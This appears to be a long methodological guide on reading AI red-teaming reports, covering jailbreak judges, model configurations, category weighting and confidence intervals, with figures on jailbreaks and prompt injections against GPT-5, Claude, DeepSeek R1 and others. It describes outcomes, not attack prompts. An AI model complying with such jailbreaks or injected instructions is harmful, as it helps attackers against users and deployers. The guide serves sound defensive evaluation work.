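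The study is strong evidence about false positives, especially for attacks that make many attempts. One of the four attacks made up to 10,000 attempts per request, so even a good judge had many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, that attack had the highest ASR before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for precision and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

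### The case for automated judges

People can't read everything a modern test produces. In the first stage of their test, Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 jailbreaks on 40 goals and four models, which makes 240,000 combinations. Reading the replies at one minute each would take 4,000 hours. A test small enough for people to read in full would have larger random errors.

An automated judge can also be more consistent than a team of people, who get tired and interpret instructions differently. But the vendor has to keep the judge's version and settings constant, because the judge used by Monteuuis and colleagues gave conflicting verdicts when its temperature was above zero.

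Specific rubrics help judges label attacks accurately. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies, using the same underlying model for the five that needed one. JADES, which uses weighted sub-questions, did best, with 92.3% accuracy on the first set and 95.2% on the second, and false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT's rubric came second on both. JailbreakBench, which uses a single overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate on the second set, but more than a third of the successes it marked were wrong. The second set is better evidence of JADES's quality because a rival judge's developers built it, whereas the JADES team built the first.

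Davis and colleagues used a different method. They show a model only the reply, ask it what request that reply would answer, and check whether its guess matches the original request better than a set of similar decoys. For the attack whose ASR had ranged from 6% to 88%, this narrowed the spread between judge models from 82 percentage points to 12. The method rarely mistakes a refusal for a success, but it misses many real successes, and they warn against using it by itself to certify a model as safe.

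In some tests, automated judges agree with people nearly as often as people agree with one another. *DoubtProbe* (2026) had three experts label 50 replies from each type of attack. GPT-4o agreed with the majority label on 98.3% of them, while the experts' agreement with one another was 99.1%. *Defense-as-Skill* checked its two judges of agents' actions and found agreement of 94% and 98%. Every error it found was a failed attack marked as a success, so its ASRs are more likely to be too high than too low.

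Even a mediocre judge can be good enough to distinguish an attack that works most of the time from one that hardly ever does. Wan and colleagues tested a second attack, which edits a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse. All eight judges rated it far above the first attack, by margins of 58 to 91 points. The judge's error rates become decisive when two products are a few points apart, or when a vendor claims an ASR near zero.

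### Ask for a human-labelled sample

A vendor should have people label a random sample of replies for each target and each attack, without showing them the judge's verdicts. If successes are rare, a single random sample will contain too few to measure how many the judge misses. The vendor can instead sample separately from the replies the judge marked as successes and those it didn't, then scale each sample's results to the size of its group.

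In the invented bank test, the judge marked 90 of 1,000 replies as successes. Suppose people label 50 of those 90 and confirm 35, or 70%. They also label 100 of the 910 unmarked replies and find one success the judge missed. The estimated number of real successes is then 0.70 × 90 + 0.01 × 910, or about 72, so the rate per attempt is 7.2% instead of 9%. Finding one more missed success among the 100 would add about nine to the estimate, so labelling plenty of unmarked replies is worthwhile.

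The vendor should also report how often two people agreed on the same reply. Raw agreement can mislead when successes are rare. If two people each marked 5% of replies at random, they would still agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If those two people agreed on 95% of replies, kappa would be only 0.47. That would suggest the criterion is unclear, and no judge can apply an unclear criterion accurately.

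Timm and colleagues set a good example for vendors. They wrote a separate rubric for each goal and counted a reply as a success only if it passed three automated checks, for compliance, relevance and harmful content. Five members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 attempts, and two people independently labelled a fifth of them, with a kappa of 0.80. The automated checks wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so they probably understate how vulnerable the weaker models are. The report also breaks the errors down by model and type of harm. The checks missed 33% of successes in biology but 11.4% in cyber attacks, so comparing a model's raw attack success rates in those two areas would be unfair.

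Even this check may understate the share of successes that the judge misses. After the first round of labelling, reviewers rechecked the 84 attempts on which the judge and the labellers disagreed, but not those on which they agreed. This could only make the judge look better, and it cut the share of missed successes from 28.5% to 23.6%. For the two weaker models, the sample also contained roughly equal numbers of attempts that the judge had marked as successes and attempts that it had not. The judge could miss a larger share of successes in a run where it marks few attempts.

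The sample contained no confirmed successes against Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so it can't show how often the judge misses successes on the strongest models. The first labellers had marked five of GPT-5.5's replies as successes, and the judge had not. Reviewers who couldn't see the earlier verdicts agreed with the judge on all five.

Few vendors publish anything comparable. A buyer can still ask for 50 successes picked at random, with the original requests, and read them. If 20 are refusals, jokes or answers to a different question, about 40% of the vendor's successes are probably not real. To find successes the judge missed, the buyer would also have to read some of the failures.

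## Find out which configuration of the model was attacked

Even a perfectly scored test applies only to the system that produced the replies, and a model's name doesn't identify that system. In June 2026 Anthropic launched one set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of approved organisations with some of those safeguards lifted. When Fable 5's filters flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the reply. A vendor that attacks "Fable 5" with requests for malware may therefore be measuring the filters and Opus 4.8.

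### The layers around a model

The target configuration is everything about the tested system besides the model's name. Changing any part of it can affect the attack success rate (ASR).

| Layer | What it is | What a vendor should state |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and version | The trained model itself | Exact model identifier and date of the test |
| System prompt | The deployer's standing instructions | The text, or at least who wrote it |
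| Reasoning mode | Whether the model works through a problem before answering | On, off or level of effort |
| Temperature | How random the choice of words is | The value |
| Provider filters | Classifiers run by the model's developer or cloud host | Which were on, and what happens to a blocked request |
| Guardrails | Separate filters added by the deployer | Product, version and threshold |
| Tools | What the model can read and do, such as browse or run code | The tools and their permissions |

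Vendors often attack a model through its API, the interface that other software uses to send it requests, but customers of the developer's own app use a different configuration. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps put a system prompt at the start of every conversation, and Anthropic's updates to that prompt don't apply to the API. Outsiders can't reproduce the app's configuration exactly, because for current models Anthropic publishes only one version of the prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

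A bare API isn't necessarily unprotected. The model still has its safety training, and the provider may still run filters on the traffic.

### How an 11 became an 89%

The number that made SPLX's August 2025 report on GPT-5 well known does not appear in the report. SPLX, which sells prompt hardening, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against each of three GPT-5 configurations: no system prompt, a basic prompt, and a prompt from its own hardening software. It also ran the same suite against OpenAI's older GPT-4o. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The third column, which is not from SPLX, is 100 minus the overall score.

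| Model and prompt | Overall | 100 minus overall | Security | Safety | Business alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, none | 11 | 89 | 2.26 | 13.57 | 1.74 |
| GPT-5, basic | 57 | 43 | 43.27 | 57.15 | 43.06 |
| GPT-5, hardened | 55 | 45 | 55.40 | 51.57 | 67.32 |
| GPT-4o, none | 29 | 71 | 81.95 | 20.06 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 81 | 19 | 52.37 | 94.54 | 72.03 |
| GPT-4o, hardened | 97 | 3 | 94.40 | 97.62 | 98.82 |

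Some outlets presented the results as scores. CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) and SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* gave them by category, and SecureWorld's *GPT-5 Under the Microscope* (2025) reported 11 out of 100.

Some outlets subtracted the overall score of 11 from 100 and reported the result as a failure rate. Security Boulevard's *It Took a Day for SPLX, NeuralTrust to Jailbreak OpenAI’s GPT-5* (2025) reported that the model without a system prompt "failed 89% of the time". Information Security Buzz wrote on 12 August that it "will fall for a whopping 89% of attacks", and presented the score of 11 as a consequence of the failure rate.

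The label kept changing after that. Security Buzz's *Researchers Expose GPT-5 Jailbreak Flaws, Outperformed by Hardened GPT-4o* reports an "89% jailbreak success rate". i-HLS's *Security Testing Reveals Major Vulnerabilities in GPT-5’s Default Configuration* applies the 89% to "over 1,000 adversarial prompts" and calls the 11 a security score, although the security score was 2.26. VentureBeat later listed the number as a "raw ASR" in a table of one-attempt rates.

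*AI Social Engineering*, a page on the United Nations University (UNU) website, makes a further mistake in reporting that GPT-5 with basic safety measures "failed 43% of business alignment tests". The model's score in that category was 43, so UNU's method of subtracting the score from 100 would have given a failure rate of 57%.

SPLX's report doesn't support calling the 89% an ASR. SPLX never defines its overall score, and the score covers much more than jailbreaks. The GPT-4o results show how misleading it can be to subtract that score from 100. Security Boulevard and Information Security Buzz both reported a 71% failure rate for GPT-4o without a system prompt. But SPLX scored the same configuration 81.95 for security, a category that covers jailbreaks, prompt injections and access to sensitive data. Subtracting that from 100 leaves about 18%.

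### What SPLX's table can support

SPLX's business alignment category tests, among other things, whether a model refuses tasks outside its domain. A model with no system prompt has no domain. A bank may want its chatbot to decline a request for a cake recipe, but a bare model that supplies the recipe has done nothing wrong. The scores of 0.00 and 1.74 mostly reflect the lack of business instructions, which explains GPT-4o's score of exactly 0.00 better than a security weakness does.

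GPT-4o's security score fell from 81.95 to 52.37 when SPLX added a basic system prompt that was supposed to protect the model. Part of the drop may come from tests that try to extract secrets from the system prompt, since these can succeed only when there is one. But they can't account for all 30 points unless SPLX weighted the tests very unevenly, because bare GPT-5 would have passed them too, and it scored only 2.26 in the same category. The basic prompt may have made GPT-4o easier to attack, or 81.95 may be an error. SPLX doesn't comment on the drop.

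The hardened prompt did better than GPT-5's overall scores suggest, though not as well as SPLX advertises. Compared with the basic prompt, it raised GPT-5's security score by 12 points and its business alignment score by 24, but lowered its safety score by nearly 6. GPT-5 scored 100 for hallucination and trustworthiness with both prompts. An unweighted average of the four categories would put the hardened prompt ahead, 69 to 61, but SPLX's overall score puts it behind, 55 to 57. If SPLX used the same weights for both prompts, safety must count more than twice as much as security. With about 1,000 scenarios per configuration, the two-point difference in overall score could easily be due to chance.

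A safety score of 51.57 is still hard to reconcile with SPLX's "enterprise-grade" label. The hardening helped GPT-4o much more, raising its overall score from 81 to 97.

SPLX also leaves unclear which configuration of GPT-5 it attacked. OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. SPLX describes this arrangement but doesn't state which model it called or what reasoning setting it used. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* reports that NeuralTrust, which announced its own GPT-5 jailbreak at the same time, named its target as "gpt-5-chat". The two companies may have attacked different systems.

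The origin of the basic prompt is just as unclear. SPLX calls the prompt "minimal" and "generic" in its method section but attributes it to OpenAI in its list of findings. UNU assumed it was ChatGPT's standard protection. If SPLX wrote the prompt, the score of 57 doesn't describe ChatGPT.

OpenAI and Microsoft reported much better results. SC Media notes that OpenAI found GPT-5 comparable to GPT-4o and o3 on StrongREJECT, an academic jailbreak benchmark. Microsoft's red team considered GPT-5's safety profile among the strongest of any OpenAI model. Ante Gojsalic, SPLX's chief technology officer, told CyberScoop that the two companies had probably run tests that were "not industry relevant". That may be true, but a test that marks a bare model down for having no business instructions isn't very relevant to industry either. SPLX's results are decent evidence that GPT-5 needed a system prompt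 before a company deployed it, but weak evidence that ChatGPT had become less safe for its users.

### The same model with and without a system prompt

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a cleaner test of what a system prompt does. Anthropic tested responses to harmful requests in seven languages, first through the API with no system prompt and then on claude.ai, its consumer app, with a near-final version of the app's prompt. It left its extra production safeguards off both times.

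Anthropic reports the percentage of harmful requests for which the model's reply didn't facilitate the harm. Because Anthropic defines what it counted, readers can subtract that figure from 100 to get the percentage for which the reply did. The results are closer to baseline rates than to ASRs, since the test measures how a model handles harmful requests rather than how it withstands jailbreaks.

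| Model | Harmful replies, API without a system prompt | Harmful replies, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% |

Fable 5.1 was the worst of the four on the bare API but practically tied for the best in the app. A buyer choosing between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from the API results would pick Opus 5, which would be the wrong choice if the model were going to run with a prompt like Anthropic's.

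Part of the API gap comes from strict grading. Most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic counts such replies as failures, even though many discouraged drug use.

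The prompt helped more with some subjects than others. In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time on the API and 94% in the app. In conversations about elections, the rates were 90% on the API and 88% in the app, which is well within the margin of error. Anthropic had revised the prompt's wording on self-harm shortly before launch, after its reviewers found weaknesses there, which probably explains some of the contrast. A bank that builds on the API shouldn't expect the same improvement from a prompt about accounts and loans.

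The prompt had a small cost. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests on the API and 0.34% of them in the app.

### Reasoning mode

xAI offers Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on or off. Conley and Chang tested both versions for Cisco with the same attacks. With reasoning on, the multi-turn ASR fell from 88.30% to 43.47%, a drop of 44.83 percentage points, and the single-turn ASR fell from 34.15% to 23.98%. The multi-turn drop is far too large to be due to chance. Conley and Chang argue that developers should publish the safety effects of such settings, because the people who use a finished product usually can't see which ones the deployer chose.

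The result doesn't show that reasoning protects models in general. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne's digest of Anthropic's figures, reports that extended thinking made little difference when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer. A single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time with extended thinking and 20.0% without. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking more than doubled the one-attempt ASR in Anthropic's computer-use test. Anthropic tested prompt injections and Cisco tested mostly jailbreaks, so the sizes of the effects aren't comparable. But a vendor that reports an ASR without stating the reasoning setting has left out something that could halve or double the figure.

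Temperature matters mainly when the attacker gets many attempts, as Chouldechova and colleagues found.

### Tools and filters

VentureBeat reports that prompt injections against Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a coding environment, even after 200 attempts and with no added safeguards. In the computer-use test, they succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios within the same number of attempts. Anthropic tests coding and computer use with separate sets of scenarios, so some of the gap may come from the tasks rather than the tools. VentureBeat nonetheless describes the comparison as moving "that same attack" to a different setting.

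Adding safeguards lowered the attack success rate in the computer-use test from 78.6% to 57.1%. This is a real improvement, but the test was very small, and the difference was probably three scenarios out of 14.

A model can also score well because of its filters, and the score alone doesn't show this. The security vendor Reco found that Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 earned almost the same safety scores in its tests. Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, while Opus 4.8 did so 1% of the time and usually explained why it was refusing. Reco attributes Fable 5's score mainly to suppression rather than reasoning. A judge would correctly record either an empty response or an explained refusal as a failed attack. But if Fable 5's empty responses came from its filters, as seems likely, its score is weak evidence of how the same weights would behave for a customer with the filters lifted.

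### Version changes

A new model version can change the ASR for some customers and not for others. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the rate of harmful replies rose from 3.06% to 5.33% on the bare API but did not change in Anthropic's app. A company that built its own product on the API and upgraded without retesting would have taken on this weakness.

Cisco's figures include several pairs of model versions. GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower single-turn ASR than GPT-5.2, but almost the same multi-turn ASR. Claude Opus's multi-turn ASR rose from 11.16% for version 4.5 to 16.20% for version 4.6. That increase could be due to chance if attacks in the same conversation tended to succeed together, so it only weakly suggests that the newer model was more vulnerable.

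A model's full name matters as well as its version number, because a headline about "GPT-5.4" could refer to GPT-5.4 itself or to the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini or GPT-5.4 Nano. Mini and Nano had multi-turn ASRs of 12.18% and 12.61%, about half that of GPT-5.4.

Published results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record the launch of Fable 5.2 on 9 November, five months after Fable 5 and about ten weeks after the system card for Fable 5.1. A vendor's figure for "Claude Fable" needs at least the version number. If the vendor attacked a product with its own prompt and filters, the figure also needs a date, because the developer can change either without renaming the model.

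### Bare model or deployed product

Testing the bare model better shows what a developer's training achieved. Filters and prompts can hide a badly trained model, and comparing two protected products can't show whether the model or its protection made the difference. A bare result also gives some idea of what happens when a filter misses an attack. Conley and Chang tested base models for Cisco and state that their results don't describe deployed products with system prompts and content filters.

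A buyer's customers and attackers will talk to a system with instructions, filters and perhaps tools, not to the bare model. The ranking of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 reversed when Anthropic added a prompt, so a buyer can't assume that the model with the lower attack success rate when tested bare will also be the safer product.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the problems with testing Fable 5 with or without its filters, though it is about the model's capabilities rather than its safety. A score without the filters is for a version the public can't use, and a score with them may become outdated because Anthropic can adjust the filters at any time.

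Anthropic publishes both kinds of result and labels them. Vendors could do the same, and the difference between the two would be useful to buyers. If a product resists attacks only because of its system prompt, a buyer who replaces that prompt loses the protection.

The deployed result should count for more in a decision to buy or launch a product. It has to come from the buyer's own deployment, since neither claude.ai's rates nor the bare API's measure the bank's chatbot. The bank can give the vendor access to a copy of its chatbot with the real prompt, filters and tools, and repeat the test whenever one of them changes.

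## See which harms were tested and how they were weighted

An overall attack success rate (ASR) depends on which harms a vendor tested and how much each one counts, because models resist some harmful requests much better than others. Two vendors can therefore publish very different ASRs for the same deployed chatbot, even if they use the same attack methods and judge.

### One model, two headlines

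Suppose attacks on a model succeed 2% of the time for chemical and biological weapons, 10% for cybercrime, 40% for hate speech and 60% for specialised advice, meaning medical, legal or financial advice that the model should leave to a professional. Most of the goals in Test A involve weapons and cybercrime, while most of those in Test B involve hate speech and specialised advice.

| Category | ASR | Weight in Test A | Points added | Weight in Test B | Points added |
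|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 2% | 40% | 0.8 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Cybercrime | 10% | 40% | 4.0 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Hate speech | 40% | 10% | 4.0 | 40% | 16.0 |
| Specialised advice | 60% | 10% | 6.0 | 40% | 24.0 |
| Headline ASR | | | 14.8% | | 41.2% |

The headline is a weighted average:

headline ASR = w₁ × ASR₁ + w₂ × ASR₂ + …

Each w is one category's weight, and the weights add up to 1. With these four rates, a vendor could report any headline rate between 2% and 60% by changing only the weights.

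A vendor may weight categories without saying so. If it divides all successes by all goals, each category's weight is its share of the goals. Conley and Chang pool Cisco's results this way, which researchers call a micro average. A macro average gives each category's rate equal weight, which produces 28% here. Promptfoo lists the choice between the two among its nine questions.

Near-duplicate requests also give a subject more weight. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the study of 17 jailbreak methods discussed earlier, found 24 requests about bombs in AdvBench, an older list of harmful requests. A model with a weakness on that one subject would fail many times.

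Different weights can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model is worse in every category, at 4%, 15%, 50% and 70%. Test A would give it a headline rate of 19.6%. A buyer who compared that with the first model's 41.2% from Test B would think the worse model was twice as safe. With the category rates, the buyer could avoid this mistake by applying the same weights to both models.

### Weighting by severity

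*Introducing the CASI Leaderboard*, from the security company F5, calls the traditional ASR misleading because it treats all attacks as equal. F5 prefers an index called CASI. CalypsoAI (2025), which has also published CASI rankings, says the index includes severity of impact and attack complexity. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) calculates a risk score from impact, likelihood and attack success rates.

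F5 has a point that producing a swear word shouldn't count the same as helping with a nerve agent. But someone has to choose the severity weights, and that choice can change the headline rate as much as the choice of goals can. Suppose the four categories have equal numbers of goals, and a vendor counts a weapons success as 100, a cybercrime success as 10, a hate speech success as 2 and an advice success as 1. The weighted result is 3.9%, far below either headline rate in the table, because attacks succeed least often on the most harmful requests.

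Because that 3.9% is a severity-weighted index, it isn't the share of tests in which an attack worked, and a vendor shouldn't call it an ASR. The vendor should publish the severity weights and the unweighted category rates next to the index.

### Requests that break no rule

A goal list can also contain requests that are fine for a model to answer. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 "forbidden" questions, ten for each of 16 categories drawn from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. They took some from older lists and generated others with a language model, and two people checked that each question violated the policy for its category.

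Eight models received the questions with no attack applied. The baseline success rate ranged from 31% for Llama 2 to 52% for Vicuna, both open models. In a category about disclosing the use of AI, the average across the models reached 94%.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the questions to check whether the models were really that unsafe. The adult content category included requests for tips on using adult dating apps and for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. The researchers didn't think answering these would violate the companies' policies under any reasonable reading.

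They looked most closely at the ten questions about political activities, comparing them with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. The policy barred users from performing or facilitating political campaigning or lobbying, including by generating campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. Answering one question, about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, would clearly have broken the policy, and Llama 3 refused it. Seven of the other questions were borderline and two were acceptable.

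Most of the ten questions ask whether the model can do something but don't give it enough detail to do so. One asks for campaign materials based on the interests of various demographic groups. Llama 3 replied that it could help, asked which groups, and seems to have assumed that the user meant a marketing campaign. If a judge counts this reply as a successful attack, it records a political violation even though neither the user nor the model mentioned politics.

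Chu and colleagues had drawn a stronger conclusion from this category, that attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading, and I think the ten questions support that criticism.

The audit covers only one of the 16 categories in detail, and its borderline verdicts depend on how broadly one reads the word "facilitate". A strict reader could count eight of the ten questions as violations. Other categories look sounder. The models complied with only 6% of the plain requests for hate speech and harassment, which suggests that they classified those requests as harmful.

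### Ask plainly, category by category

A vendor can expose this kind of problem by sending every goal with no attack and reporting the results by category. Promptfoo recommends running this baseline check before any jailbreaks. The table shows what the check reveals in Chu and colleagues' data, averaged across models and attack methods.

| Category | Asked plainly | Under attack | Change in points |
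|---|---|---|---|
| AI usage disclosure | 94% | 64% | −30 |
| Political activities | 86% | 67% | −19 |
| Adult content | 83% | 61% | −22 |
| Terrorist content | 8% | 34% | +26 |
| Hate, unfairness or harassment | 6% | 38% | +32 |
| Disinformation | 8% | 47% | +39 |

Six of the 16 categories had baseline success rates above 75%, and the attacks lowered the rate in all six. Wrapping an ordinary question in a jailbreak can garble it or make the model more likely to refuse. Those six categories produced about three quarters of the baseline successes. Without them, the average baseline rate would fall from 41% to about 15%.

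Chu and colleagues ranked political activities among the easiest categories to attack and hate speech among the hardest. That ranking is correct for raw ASR, but the attacks raised ASR by 32 points for hate speech and lowered it by 19 points for political activities.

The main result of the MLCommons benchmark is a "Resilience Gap", which *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) defines as the share of safe replies to plain requests minus the share under attack. In a test of 39 text models, attacks raised the share of unsafe replies from 11% to 37% for hate, but only from 41% to 47% for sexual content. Of the 12 categories, sexual content had the smallest increase but the highest unsafe rate under attack.

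A baseline may be high because the requests are harmless, the models are lax, or the judge is too strict. Someone has to read a sample of the requests and replies to tell which.

Subtracting the baseline can also hide how many goals the attacks gained and how many they lost, which Goel and colleagues track separately. Suppose plain requests reach 40 of the 200 goals in the invented bank test, and attacks reach 60. The difference is 20 goals. But if the attacks failed on ten of the goals that plain requests had reached, they also reached 30 new ones. The most useful figure is 30 of the 160 goals that the chatbot had refused when asked plainly, or 19%.

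Some vendors state their results against a baseline. Unit 42 reported that one of its jailbreak techniques can raise the ASR by more than 60% on average compared with plain attack prompts. The comparison is helpful, but the wording is ambiguous. From a baseline of 20%, a 60% increase could mean 32% if it is relative, or 80% if it is in percentage points.

A benchmark's name may not show whether a score is a baseline or a result under attack. According to Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page, Stanford's HELM leaderboard sends HarmBench's harmful requests directly, while the original test wraps them in 16 attack methods. The two also use different judges, so subtracting one score from the other wouldn't isolate the effect of the attacks.

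### What Cisco's average hides

Conley and Chang break down Cisco's single-turn results by content type. Across the 15 models, the ASR was highest for hate speech (27.53%), profanity (26.46%) and specialised advice (23.18%). They recommend retesting these three types before each release.

A single percentage for a model wouldn't show which of these it fails on, and buyers won't care about them equally. Bad investment advice could cost a bank's customers money. Profanity would embarrass the bank but might not matter in a game for adults. None of the three rates is much use for judging the risk that a model will help someone make a weapon.

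The failures are less clustered than Conley and Chang's description of them as "concentrated" suggests. Their results for individual models imply an overall single-turn ASR of 17% to 22%, so the rate for specialised advice was only slightly above average. A category with a high rate also doesn't necessarily account for a large share of the failures, because that share depends on how many prompts of each type the test contained.

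The rate for each content type is an average over very different models. The Claude models all had overall single-turn ASRs below 4%, so a buyer considering one of them shouldn't expect it to produce hate speech at the average rate of 27.53%.

The rates also don't show that models produce one kind of harm more readily than another, because Cisco used deliberately difficult prompts for some sensitive subjects, such as violence and self-harm. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's exam in one subject and a graduate exam in another. They consider category rates comparable if the requests come from real use of a deployed system, because the rates then measure how often the system produces harmful output in practice.

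Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* avoids the weighting problem by publishing separate rates for chemical and biological weapons. Each figure below is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Adding profanity tests would not change these rates. Attacks seeking help with biological weapons succeeded about twice as often on Gemini 4 Neon as on GPT-6.2 Astra. Comparing across a row is riskier, because the biological attacks may have been better. The two rates also leave out hate speech and financial advice, so the bank would need other tests.

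### Three kinds of selective reporting

A vendor that tests many categories has to leave most of them out of its headline. This misleads readers when the vendor picks which categories to include based on their results and doesn't show the rest.

The simplest way to make a success rate look high is to headline the categories where the attack succeeded most often, as NeuralTrust did when it announced its Echo Chamber attack with a success rate "above 90%". Only four of its eight categories reached that level. If each category's rate equaled the threshold reported in SecurityWeek, the equally weighted average would be about 75%, though the true average was probably somewhat higher. There is no evidence that NeuralTrust meant to mislead anyone, and the lower rates came from its own tests. Phrases such as "up to" and "in categories such as" are worth looking for, especially where the vendor gives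 no overall rate.

Small samples exaggerate the worst category further. NeuralTrust describes 20 attempts per category on each model, which makes 160 across eight categories, but it reports 200. If the true ASR were 50% in all eight categories, the highest measured rate with 20 attempts in each would typically be about 66% by chance.

A vendor can also drop categories after seeing the results. In the four-category example, the equally weighted ASR is 28%. Dropping weapons raises it to 37%, while dropping hate speech and advice lowers it to 6%. A reader can check for this by comparing the categories in the method section with those in the results, and by checking that the tests in each category add up to the total number of tests.

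One chart of multi-turn results in Cisco's study shows only the categories with the highest ASRs, the lowest of which is 41.33%. The average across all the models was about 28%, and attacks involving bomb threats succeeded in only 2 of 54 tries (3.70%). Conley and Chang explain the omission in the caption and report the bomb threat figure, but a journalist who copies the chart without its caption would make the models look much more vulnerable than they were.

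Leaving out a category is more defensible when the reason is unrelated to whether the attacks worked. Conley and Chang omitted a sixth attack strategy from another chart because they had too few tests of it per model. Chu and colleagues excluded crimes involving children before testing began.

The third kind of selection is choosing goals or prompts because they have already succeeded. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 prompts that each work 5% of the time. About 50 will succeed on the first run. If the vendor reports only those 50 results, its ASR is 100%, but sending the same 50 prompts again would give an ASR of about 5%.

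Real prompts differ in strength, so a set selected for past success usually succeeds more often than the average prompt when run again, but less often than it did the first time. Words such as "curated", "proven" and "known to work" are the usual signs of this selection. Cisco chose its single-turn prompts partly for their high success rates, and Unit 42 tested guardrails only with jailbreaks that had worked before.

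Selecting strong prompts is reasonable for a hard test, because a guardrail that blocks only weak attacks is of little use. The vendor should run the prompts again after selecting them and name the models used in the selection. Otherwise, those models will look weaker than models that weren't used.

### When a narrow test is right

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states in its summary that FAR.AI's leaderboard covers only chemical, biological and cyber attacks. That scope suits a reader who wants to know about the most dangerous misuse, because including profanity would make the results a less clear measure of it.

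A buyer with one use should likewise test that use. The bank could use most of its 200 goals to test for fraud, leaks of other customers' data and unlicensed financial advice, and a few to test for hate speech that a customer could screenshot and share. It can find common requests in its own chat logs, but it also needs to include rare ones that would do serious damage.

The bank should set the categories and weights before the test starts and ask for a separate result for each goal. Unit 42 did something similar in a study of AI apps, calculating an ASR for each combination of goal and attack strategy. If the vendor later advertises the result, it should state in the headline what the chatbot is used for. An ASR of 5% for a bank's chatbot on fraud and financial advice is useful to other banks, but it doesn't show that the underlying model is safe for a school.

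## Work out what a 0% or a 100% result can show

An attack success rate (ASR) of 0% or 100% is still an estimate, and readers can calculate how far the true rate might be from it. In January 2025 Cisco reported that it had jailbroken DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on every request it tried. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that no attack had succeeded against three of its models in a test of coding agents. Cisco sells protection for AI systems and Anthropic sells a coding agent, so each company had a commercial interest in its result.

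### Fifty successes out of fifty

Cisco drew 50 harmful requests at random from the 400 in the HarmBench benchmark and ran an automated jailbreaking algorithm on each. The algorithm found a jailbreak for all 50.

If the true ASR is p and the requests are independent, the chance of 50 successes in a row is p^50. That chance is 61% if the true rate is 99%, 8% if it is 95%, and only 0.5% if it is 90%. So a result of 50 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of 95%, but hard to reconcile with 90%.

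A 95% confidence interval turns this reasoning into a range. It contains the true rates that could plausibly have produced the result, and the method behind it captures the true rate in at least 95% of tests if its assumptions hold. The usual interval leaves a 2.5% risk of error at each end, so for n successes in n tests the lower limit is

lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

For 50 tests that is 92.9%. Cisco's 100% therefore means "probably somewhere between 93% and 100%".

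The margin-of-error formula in most introductory textbooks, 1.96 × √(ASR × (1 − ASR) ÷ n), doesn't work when the ASR is 0% or 100%, because it gives a margin of zero however few tests there were. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. Two standard alternatives, the Wilson interval and the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval, both give a lower limit of 93% for R1.

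Even if 50 out of 50 HarmBench requests succeed, up to about 26 of the full set of 400 could still fail. The result is a weaker guide to other harmful requests, because HarmBench isn't a random sample of what criminals ask for. Its categories include copyright violations, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*.

### Which of these models really differ

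Cisco compared R1 with five other models. The intervals below are exact ones, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Successes out of 50 | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% | 93% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48 | 96% | 86% to 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 86% | 73% to 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32 | 64% | 49% to 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 23% to 51% |
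| o1-preview | 13 | 26% | 15% to 40% |

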